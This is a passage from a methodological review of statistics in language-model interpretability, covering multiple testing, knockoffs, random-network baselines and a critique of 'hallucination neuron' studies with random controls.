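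Research on neurons has no standard procedure for any of this. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists multiple testing for screens of thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make.

### Testing on new data

Measuring the chosen neurons on new data removes the exaggeration, however the researcher chose them. The ten noise neurons would drop from 74% to 50%, and the neuron with a true correlation of 0.15 would average 0.15. Using new data also reduces the number of tests the researcher needs to correct for from 348,160 to ten.

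Splitting a fixed dataset makes the selection less reliable. With 250 answers for choosing neurons and 250 for testing them, the strongest noise correlation in the first half rises from 0.21 to about 0.30, so neurons that correlate by chance displace more of those with real correlations. Researchers who study language models can often avoid this by collecting more text, which takes far less effort than scanning more people.

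The new data must also be independent of the old. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend splitting brain scans by whole recording sessions, because measurements taken close together resemble each other. The equivalent for text is to keep passages from the same document, or sentences that differ by one word, on the same side of the split. The test data can provide only one independent test. If the researcher sees a poor result, changes the selection and tests again on the same 250 answers, those answers have influenced the selection and can no longer test it independently.

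Stopping at a convenient moment is a less obvious way to reuse data. Suppose someone patches a neuron that has no effect, checks the result at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as *p* is below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 19% instead of 5%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes reporting confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest 95% intervals after *n* interventions are

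fixed *n*: ± √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2*n*)

any stopping time: ± √(ln(2 ÷ δₙ) ÷ 2*n*), with δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²*n*²)

After 1,000 interventions, these are ±0.04 and ±0.09, so being able to stop at any time makes the interval a little over twice as wide. A more elaborate version, which takes advantage of low variance in the scores, needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in Asiaee's experiments.

### Model-X knockoffs

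Knockoffs are artificial copies of the units. Each copy has the same correlations with the other units as the original, but the method generates it without using the label. If a unit predicts the label no better than its copy, it probably does not belong on the list.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to learned features from the middle of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones:

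1. Record the activations of 32,768 features on 4,096 sentences, and keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
2. Estimate how the 512 features vary together, and generate a knockoff of each from a normal distribution with the same covariances.
3. Train one L1-penalised probe on all 1,024 columns.
4. For each feature, subtract the absolute weight of the knockoff from the absolute weight of the original. Call the result *W*.
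5. Find the lowest threshold τ at which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −τ) ÷ (number of features with *W* ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

6. Select the features with *W* ≥ τ.

The formula works because a feature with no information about the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many clear wins are due to chance. In Enkhbayar's study, 129 of the 512 features passed the threshold of 0.158. For the formula to hold, no more than 11 can have lost by that margin or more.

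Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The method does not justify the 75% figure, because it limits false positives but not false negatives. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so a feature that encodes sentiment can fail if it duplicates another. The reported accuracy of 77.4% does not support the conclusion either, because it was measured on the sentences used to train the probe.

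The 10% guarantee depends on the knockoffs being good imitations. Learned features are never negative and are often exactly zero, and one of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences. A normal distribution does not produce values like these, so the true error rate could differ from 10%. The guarantee also does not cover the 98% of features that were filtered out based on average activation. That filter ignored the labels, so it should not create false positives, but it probably removed features that respond strongly to a few unusual phrases.

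This filter was necessary because Enkhbayar's version of the method needs more examples than units. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so applying the method to a single unfiltered layer would take more than 10,240 labelled examples.

A feature can pass a statistical test with a false-discovery correction and still have little effect on the output. Guo and colleagues selected features with such a test and then ablated them. In one example, 39 features passed the test for the task, and Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They state that they chose this example after seeing their main results, which use many prompts and separate data for selection and evaluation.

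### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., December 2025) argues that interpretability research is prone to false positives like the brain activity that an fMRI study once detected in a dead salmon. Standard methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

The paper's opening demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights in place of the salmon. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced them to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with the sentiment of the review, and a simple probe predicted that sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training data. The researchers describe both results as highly significant.

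Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the false result in the original dead salmon study, but it would not remove a reliable probe result on a network with random weights. Such a network turns the word "terrible" into much the same pattern of activations each time, so a probe can learn that the pattern goes with negative reviews. This association is real and will hold up on new sentences, but it doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

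*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the same analysis on *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computing

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

The smallest possible *p*-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

With 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, and much of the information is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent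 each token at the model's input.

A third experiment separated the two by keeping the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomising everything after them. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference between trained and random layers was highly significant by the end of the network, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

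When a study selects neurons, it should apply the same selection to the random networks, comparing the best neuron of the trained network with the best neuron of each random network, so that both sides gain the same advantage from searching. Testing every neuron separately would be impractical, because getting a *p*-value below the Bonferroni threshold for 348,160 neurons would take about seven million random networks.

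Shuffling the labels and repeating the selection takes less work, and in the worked example it would show that noise can reach 0.21 and 74%. But shuffling can be too weak a test, as *PhysSAE* (2026) found with networks trained to solve the equations of physical systems. Physical quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and so do the outputs of almost any network. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed easily. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

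Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What could still account for a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Chance, including the advantage of searching | Information that any network would pass on from the input |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Trained token embeddings |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The embeddings | Training that has little to do with the property |
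| Trained layer, activations rotated at random | Information spread across the layer, with no special role for single neurons | Neurons that encode the property but that the model doesn't use |

The rotation matters most for claims about single neurons. It keeps all the information in a layer but mixes the neurons together, so if the best mixture predicts the property as well as the best neuron does, that neuron has no special connection to the property. Méloux and colleagues point out that the rotation needs no retraining and at most one forward pass.

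They call passing such a test "a very low bar", and the test can't settle which explanation is right when several fit equally well, often because of redundancy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every circuit in a tiny trained network and found 85 that did its task perfectly. The test also can't settle cases where the model is trained but the tool that finds its features isn't fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and found that their features scored about as well for interpretability as those of fully trained ones. A correction for false correlations wouldn't help here, because the features really do respond to recognisable concepts. But that response is weak evidence that training the autoencoder recovered the model's own features.

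### Hand-picked circuits

Much of the best-known work on neurons reports no *p*-values. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits in image classifiers by choosing a few neurons, such as curve detectors, and interpreting the weights between them. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that a network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and that these studies presented a few selected ones as coherent without correcting for the number of candidates. Casper also objected that published pictures of what neurons respond to were much clearer than typical ones. Casper still regarded the circuits as good hypotheses, and thought that later, more detailed work on the curve detectors left little room for doubt.

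Olah and Jermyn defend this way of working in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024). They argue that some patterns are too complex and detailed to be noise, so that "they hold up as notable even if they're cherry picked". Their examples are Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, which showed something real no matter how many uninteresting things he had looked at first, and the weights between curve detectors. They also argue that researchers in a new field do not yet know which numbers to trust. In their own work, summary statistics made a method of training autoencoders look promising until they inspected the features.

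The strength of evidence from a cherry-picked example depends on how unlikely the pattern is to arise by chance and how many candidates were searched. Suppose a hypothesis correctly predicts the signs of all 25 weights between two neurons. If the signs were coin flips, the chance of this would be one in 34 million. That is strong evidence if the pair was chosen from 1,000 candidates. But if it was chosen from all the pairs among 348,160 neurons, there were about 61 billion candidates, and about 1,800 of them would match by chance. The evidence is also weaker if the researcher thought of the pattern after seeing the weights. If any of 1,000 patterns would have seemed equally striking, the chance of finding one among 1,000 pairs is about 3%. These calculations also assume that the signs are independent, whereas neighbouring weights in an image network tend to be similar.

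Olah and Jermyn's defence therefore works for the claim that a particular, highly structured circuit exists, especially if new images and interventions also support that claim. They add that the structure must not come from somewhere else. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, for example, produce detailed pictures that mostly reflect the image itself. Random networks are a good way to check for this.

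Casper's objection is decisive when the pattern is weak, as with a correlation of 0.21, or when the claim is about the network as a whole. Ten clear circuits do not show that most circuits are clear, however convincing each one is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems fair as long as the researchers present the circuits as hypotheses and say how many candidates they looked at, so that readers can judge how surprising the best ones are.

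## Testing a chosen subset

A researcher can check a list of neurons in several ways before making a claim about it. Some checks reuse recorded activations and take seconds, while others need thousands of new answers from the model. The table lists the checks roughly by how much computation they need and relates each to the three claims a study can make: that the neurons predict a property, that the model uses them, and that the mechanism is located only in these neurons.

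| Test | What it takes | What it can support or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Test a probe on held-out data | One fit | Supports or refutes prediction |
| Correlate the chosen neurons with all the others | Seconds | Can refute that the information lies nowhere else |
| Rank the neurons again with another penalty | One more fit | Can cast doubt on the same claim |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | 5 to 20 fits | Can cast doubt on the same claim |
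| Fit probes on random neurons from the same layers | Tens or hundreds of small fits | Supports or refutes that these neurons predict better than others |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets | New answers and new labels | Supports or refutes prediction beyond the original data |
| Ablate the chosen neurons and, separately, random ones from the same layers | Thousands of new answers | Supports or refutes use |
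| Ablate everything outside the set, and bound the effects it missed | From a few hundred passes to many thousands | Can support that the mechanism lies nowhere else |

The tests that need little compute are better at refuting claims than at supporting them. Correlating ten chosen neurons with the other 348,150 in Gemma 3 4B over 1,000 answers takes about 3.5 billion multiplications, which a laptop does in seconds. If this finds near-copies of the ten, the information is not confined to them. The copies might still have no effect on the behaviour, so the claim about the mechanism could still be true. Ablating the ten and checking whether the behaviour continues would settle that.

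### The hallucination-neuron claim

Hallucination neurons are a good case for these tests because several groups have now studied them. The claim comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, who looked for neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers incorrectly.
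2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer itself.
3. Score each neuron by the length of the vector it adds, relative to the length of its block's whole output:

score of neuron *j* = |*a*ⱼ| × ‖*v*ⱼ‖ ÷ ‖*a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ‖

4. Average the scores over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
5. Train an L1-penalised probe to distinguish the tokens of false answers from everything else, and keep the neurons with positive weights.

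In six models, this left at most 0.35 neurons per thousand. For Gemma 3 4B it left about 35 neurons, and a probe on them classified 76.9% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The advantage was similar on biomedical questions, which the probe had not been trained on. The one clear failure was on questions about things that don't exist, where the neurons chosen in Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random ones (43.1% against 50.6%).

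The evidence that the model uses these neurons is weaker. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance, such as accepting a false premise or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Over-compliance generally rose with the factor. But they report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so amplifying any 35 neurons threefold might have had some of the same effect.

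They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This was meant to exclude neurons that the model needs for other things. A later finding that suppressing these neurons does little harm to TriviaQA performance would therefore be partly circular.

In September 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the search with stricter labels and ran five tests on the results. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, with questions from TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine.

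Probes using four to nine neurons from Gemma distinguished false answers from correct ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The other tests concern whether these particular neurons are special.

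### Why an L1 probe picks almost arbitrarily

Suppose neurons E and F always have the same activation. The probe's predictions then depend only on the sum of their two weights. If the best sum is 2, the probe could put all of it on E or divide it equally:

| Weight on E | Weight on F | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An L2 penalty favours the equal split. An L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so the training objective does not favour E over F, and the outcome depends on details of the algorithm.

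Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so which one the probe keeps depends on small differences in the data. Suppose E's correlation with the label is 0.51, F's is 0.50, and their correlation with each other is 0.95. With a strong enough penalty, the probe keeps only the neuron with the higher correlation in the sample. With 500 answers, the difference between the two measured correlations has a standard error of about 0.012, which is larger than the true difference of 0.01. The probe would therefore keep F, the slightly worse neuron, in about a fifth of samples.

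The probe's choice is arbitrary only within a group of similar neurons. The probe may reliably find the group, and its predictions may be just as good whichever member it keeps. But the data do not justify giving the chosen neuron a name and a function that the rest of the group lacks.

### Correlation, resampling and a second probe

The first test in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* looks for such neighbours. For each chosen neuron in Gemma, the researchers found the unchosen neuron most strongly correlated with it, positively or negatively. The highest correlation was 0.97, and 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had one above 0.7. The researchers treat a share above about 30% as a warning sign.

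This is strong evidence against a unique set, with two qualifications. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so not every neighbour is a substitute. Some of the correlation may also come from how the score is calculated. Every neuron in a layer is divided by the length of the same block output, so all the scores in the layer rise together when that output is short. Running the same test on random neurons would have helped, because if most of them also have a neighbour with a correlation above 0.7, the chosen neurons are no more replaceable than any others.

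For the second test, the researchers drew five new training sets by sampling with replacement from the original one and repeated the selection on each. The average Jaccard overlap between the resulting neuron sets was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. The researchers suggest a minimum of 0.7.

An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share between six and seven. Two random sets of ten would almost never share any, so the probe is clearly detecting something real. If each of the ten neurons had one equally good substitute, and each fit selected one of the two at random, the sets would share five on average, an overlap of 0.33. The TriviaQA result is therefore what one would expect if some of the chosen neurons had close substitutes and others did not.

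In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found nearly the same figure in a much larger set of experiments. They refitted 60 probes with five random seeds each, covering five models, six subjects and two prompt styles. The average overlap was 0.467, and no probe had an average above 0.64. They read this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. The overlap does support that, but it also means that many of the neurons on a list would change if the probe were refitted.

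The third test compares the L1 and L2 penalties. The researchers trained a probe with an L2 penalty, took as many of its top-ranked neurons as the L1 probe had selected, and counted how many were the same. The two sets shared one of ten neurons for TriviaQA, two of eight for BioASQ and none of four for NQ-Open. The example of E and F predicts this low agreement. The test shows that "the neurons with the most weight" describes the model only when the penalty is also specified, but it does not show which ranking is better.

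A study can reduce this instability when it selects the neurons. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons that predict errors in the titles, authors and other fields of references written by Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 1.77 million neurons. They combined a large L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, an approach called the elastic net. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits, a procedure called stability selection. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

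*q*² ÷ ((2π − 1) × *N*)

where *q* is the average number of neurons selected per fit, π is the required share of fits and *N* is the number of candidates. If each fit selected 200 neurons, for example, the limit would be about 0.11. As a further check, they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, and no neuron passed.

With an L1 penalty alone, stability selection can miss a group of neurons precisely because the group has two good members. If E and F are equally good and each fit keeps only one of them, each will appear in about half of the fits, and a 60% threshold will exclude both. The L2 part of the elastic net makes each fit more likely to keep both. How well this works depends on the balance between the penalties, so it is worth checking how many excluded neurons came close to the threshold and had a correlated partner that also came close.

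Selection rules that score each neuron separately do not have this problem, but they depend on other choices. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested variants of a rule that compares the distributions of a neuron's activations in different languages. Using 50 bins instead of 400 to estimate the distributions left the set of selected neurons almost unchanged, with an overlap of 0.996. Replacing the measure of distribution overlap with similar measures also left most of the set unchanged. Measures that depend on the size of the activations selected quite different neurons, with overlaps of 0.47 and 0.58. This disagreement was informative because the researchers also intervened on those neurons, which did less damage to the target language.

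### Other datasets

The last of the five tests compares the neurons selected on different datasets. In Gemma, four neurons were selected on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, one on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and none on both BioASQ and NQ-Open.

The researchers calculate that four shared neurons would be extremely unlikely if both sets were random draws from all 348,160. This comparison is lenient, because a probe may favour the same strongly varying neurons whatever the label. But even if the probe only ever selected from 1,000 such neurons, the chance of sets of ten and eight sharing at least four would be less than one in a million. These four are therefore probably related to something that false answers in both datasets share. The single neuron shared with NQ-Open is much weaker evidence, since an overlap of that size would occur by chance about 4% of the time under the same assumption.

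A probe can transfer to a new dataset even when a search on that dataset selects different neurons. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although separate searches on the two datasets selected no neurons in common. Both searches must have found parts of a signal that many neurons carry. Successful transfer alone therefore shows that the prediction generalises, but not that a search on another dataset would select the same neurons.

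Vaddi and Vaddi found weaker transfer between subjects. They trained probes on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a probe was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. But the tasks also differ. The legal task is multiple choice, the financial task is to classify the tone of a sentence, and the code task is to say whether a program has a security flaw. Misjudging whether a program is secure is not much like inventing a fact. The drop in AUROC could reflect differences in task as much as differences in subject. The better transfer between the three sets of factual questions in Gemma fits this explanation.

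### Does ablating them matter more than ablating others?

Zeroing any neuron disturbs a model a little, so to show that the model uses the chosen neurons, a study has to compare the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating others. A layer-matched random control ablates a random set with the same number of neurons from each layer as the chosen set. Matching by layer matters because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model than a change in a late one.

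*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* includes such a control. The researchers suppressed the nine TriviaQA neurons in Gemma and tested the model on 500 questions with five random seeds. They did the same for the seven BioASQ neurons in MedGemma.

| Model and questions | Normal | Chosen neurons suppressed | Chosen neurons doubled | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
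| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The figures do not support their conclusion that suppressing the chosen neurons has a significant effect that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce. In Gemma, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.024, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 0.014. More than half of the effect therefore comes from disturbing any nine neurons in those layers. The remaining 0.010, or five questions in 500, might be specific to the chosen neurons.

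The researchers used McNemar's test to compare the normal model with the model in which the chosen neurons were suppressed. The test compares how many questions changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. The result for Gemma, *p* < 0.001, is evidence that suppression changed the accuracy, but not that suppressing the chosen neurons changed it more than suppressing random ones would.

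A direct comparison would probably have been inconclusive. If suppressing the chosen neurons and suppressing a random set led to different verdicts on 10% of the questions, the difference in accuracy on 500 questions would have a standard error of √(0.1 ÷ 500) = 0.014. Even if the five seeds were as good as 2,500 separate questions, the standard error would be 0.006, and a difference of 0.010 would still be within two standard errors of zero.

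The random control also needs more than one value. The paper gives a spread for the chosen neurons but not for the control, and doesn't state how many random sets were used. The MedGemma result suggests that the control's spread is large. Its control accuracy was 0.018 above normal, twice the size of the 0.009 fall from suppressing the chosen neurons. If random sets can move accuracy that far in either direction, neither fall is remarkable. With 99 random sets, a researcher could count how many had at least as large an effect as the chosen set and calculate a *p*-value, as with randomised networks.

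The effect was also in the wrong direction. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell. It also fell when they were doubled, which looks more like general disruption. The result is hard to interpret either way, because the selection kept every neuron with a nonzero weight and so could include neurons that are more active on correct answers. The labelling rules also counted a refusal as incorrect, so if the same rules applied here, a model that answered "I don't know" more often would have scored lower. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether suppression damages the model's general abilities.

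Other studies that used random controls found little or no specific effect on factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed hallucination neurons in three models and tested the models on 200 held-out questions per subject. The rate of false answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and zeroing random neurons changed it by almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues reported a larger effect on references, but it depends heavily on the comparison. Suppressing the neurons selected for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. Each percentage comes from about 100 references, so its standard error is about four points. Suppressing the neurons selected for years lowered accuracy on years from 48.5% to 46.5%, and suppressing those selected for venues lowered accuracy on venues from 41.2% to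 35.1%. Most of the results look good compared with the random control because the control lowered accuracy so much. Such a large drop is surprising from zeroing at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons. The random sets were matched only in number, so some of the drop could have come from hitting more sensitive layers. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced correct titles to 4.7%, but the random control covered only suppression.

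In the study of language neurons, the researchers made a convincing comparison between the chosen neurons and random ones matched on layer, number and the size of the change to their activations. Changing the random neurons had about 1% of the effect of changing the chosen ones. Matching the size of the change is useful because selection rules often favour very active neurons, and zeroing a nearly inactive neuron has almost no effect. The researchers also measured the change in loss, which registers shifts in probability too small to change an answer.

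### Do they predict better than random neurons?

A random control is just as useful for prediction, and it takes much less compute because it needs no new runs of the model. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, using the single layer that gave the best results in each model. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86. Probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well, with 0.76 to 0.86. Choosing the neurons with the best individual scores helped mainly when the set had fewer than about 50 neurons, and the advantage was gone by about 300.

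These figures probably overstate how much random neurons reveal about hallucination, because the study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, was wrong on 74% of questions from US medical licensing exams but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector given only the dataset each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, another medical model. The random neurons scored 0.79 and 0.76. For these two models, the probes may have learned to recognise little more than the type of question, and within each of the two exam datasets they were only slightly better than guessing. The evidence from Llama is better, since 500 random neurons scored 0.86, while the dataset alone would give about 0.67.

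The same study measured a neuron's activity both by its raw activation and by its share of the block's output, as in Gao and colleagues' score. The best probes with each measure differed by less than 0.01 in AUROC, but the two measures' lists of the 50 top-ranked neurons shared only one neuron in two of the models, two in another and four in Llama. A researcher who used only one measure could have presented its list as the hallucination neurons, and could not have told from the probe's accuracy that an almost entirely different list would do as well.

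Vankadaru and colleagues also tested whether changing the selected neurons affected the answers more than changing random ones. The average effect was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for the random ones, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests, although some had too few wrong answers for a fair test.

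Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, made the most careful comparison of predictions. They ranked neurons by the difference in average contribution before true and false answers, measured at the last token of the full prompt, after the question and just before the model's answer. They selected neurons on one dataset of facts and tested them on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For each size from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer.

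On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for all three models at every set size, most clearly with the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it with up to 64 neurons for Mistral and slightly with up to 128 for Llama, but never for Qwen. So a rule that picks unusually informative neurons for one set of questions may not do so for another.

With several thousand neurons, random sets from the whole model did slightly better than the selected ones, even on the dataset used for the selection. This is probably because many top-ranked neurons repeat one another, while a random set is more varied. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also tried the lowest-ranked neurons as a control, and those scored close to 0.5. That comparison alone would have made the selection look essential, but the lowest-ranked neurons are a poor control because the selection rule has already removed the useful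 neurons from that group.

Gao and colleagues selected 35 neurons in Gemma, which is well within the range where selection helps, so their 15-point advantage over random neurons is credible. It shows that the 35 are an efficient choice for a small detector. The rest of the network may still contain considerable information about false answers, since a few hundred random neurons might have done as well.

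### What to report

A reader can judge a chosen subset only if the study describes how the researchers arrived at it. A short checklist covers most of what is needed:

- The population of units. This includes the model, the layers, the kind of unit and the token positions, such as all 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, averaged over the answer.
- Every filter and threshold, in order, with the number of units left after each one and the reason for each cut-off. Filters on the examples count too, such as dropping questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.
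- The data used for choosing. The study should state which examples ranked the neurons, which ones set the thresholds or the strength of a penalty, and which ones the researchers kept for the final test.
- The controls. For random sets, this means what they were matched on, how many there were, and how much their results varied, along with a direct test of the chosen set against them.
- An estimate of what the selection missed. Depending on the claim, this could be the number of chosen neurons with a close correlate outside the set, the accuracy of a probe on the remaining neurons, or an upper bound on the effects of the nodes that the researchers did not verify.
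- The claim that the tests support. For the nine TriviaQA neurons in Gemma, the evidence is good that they predict false answers and weak that the model uses them to produce those answers. The tests contradict the idea that the information lies only in those nine.
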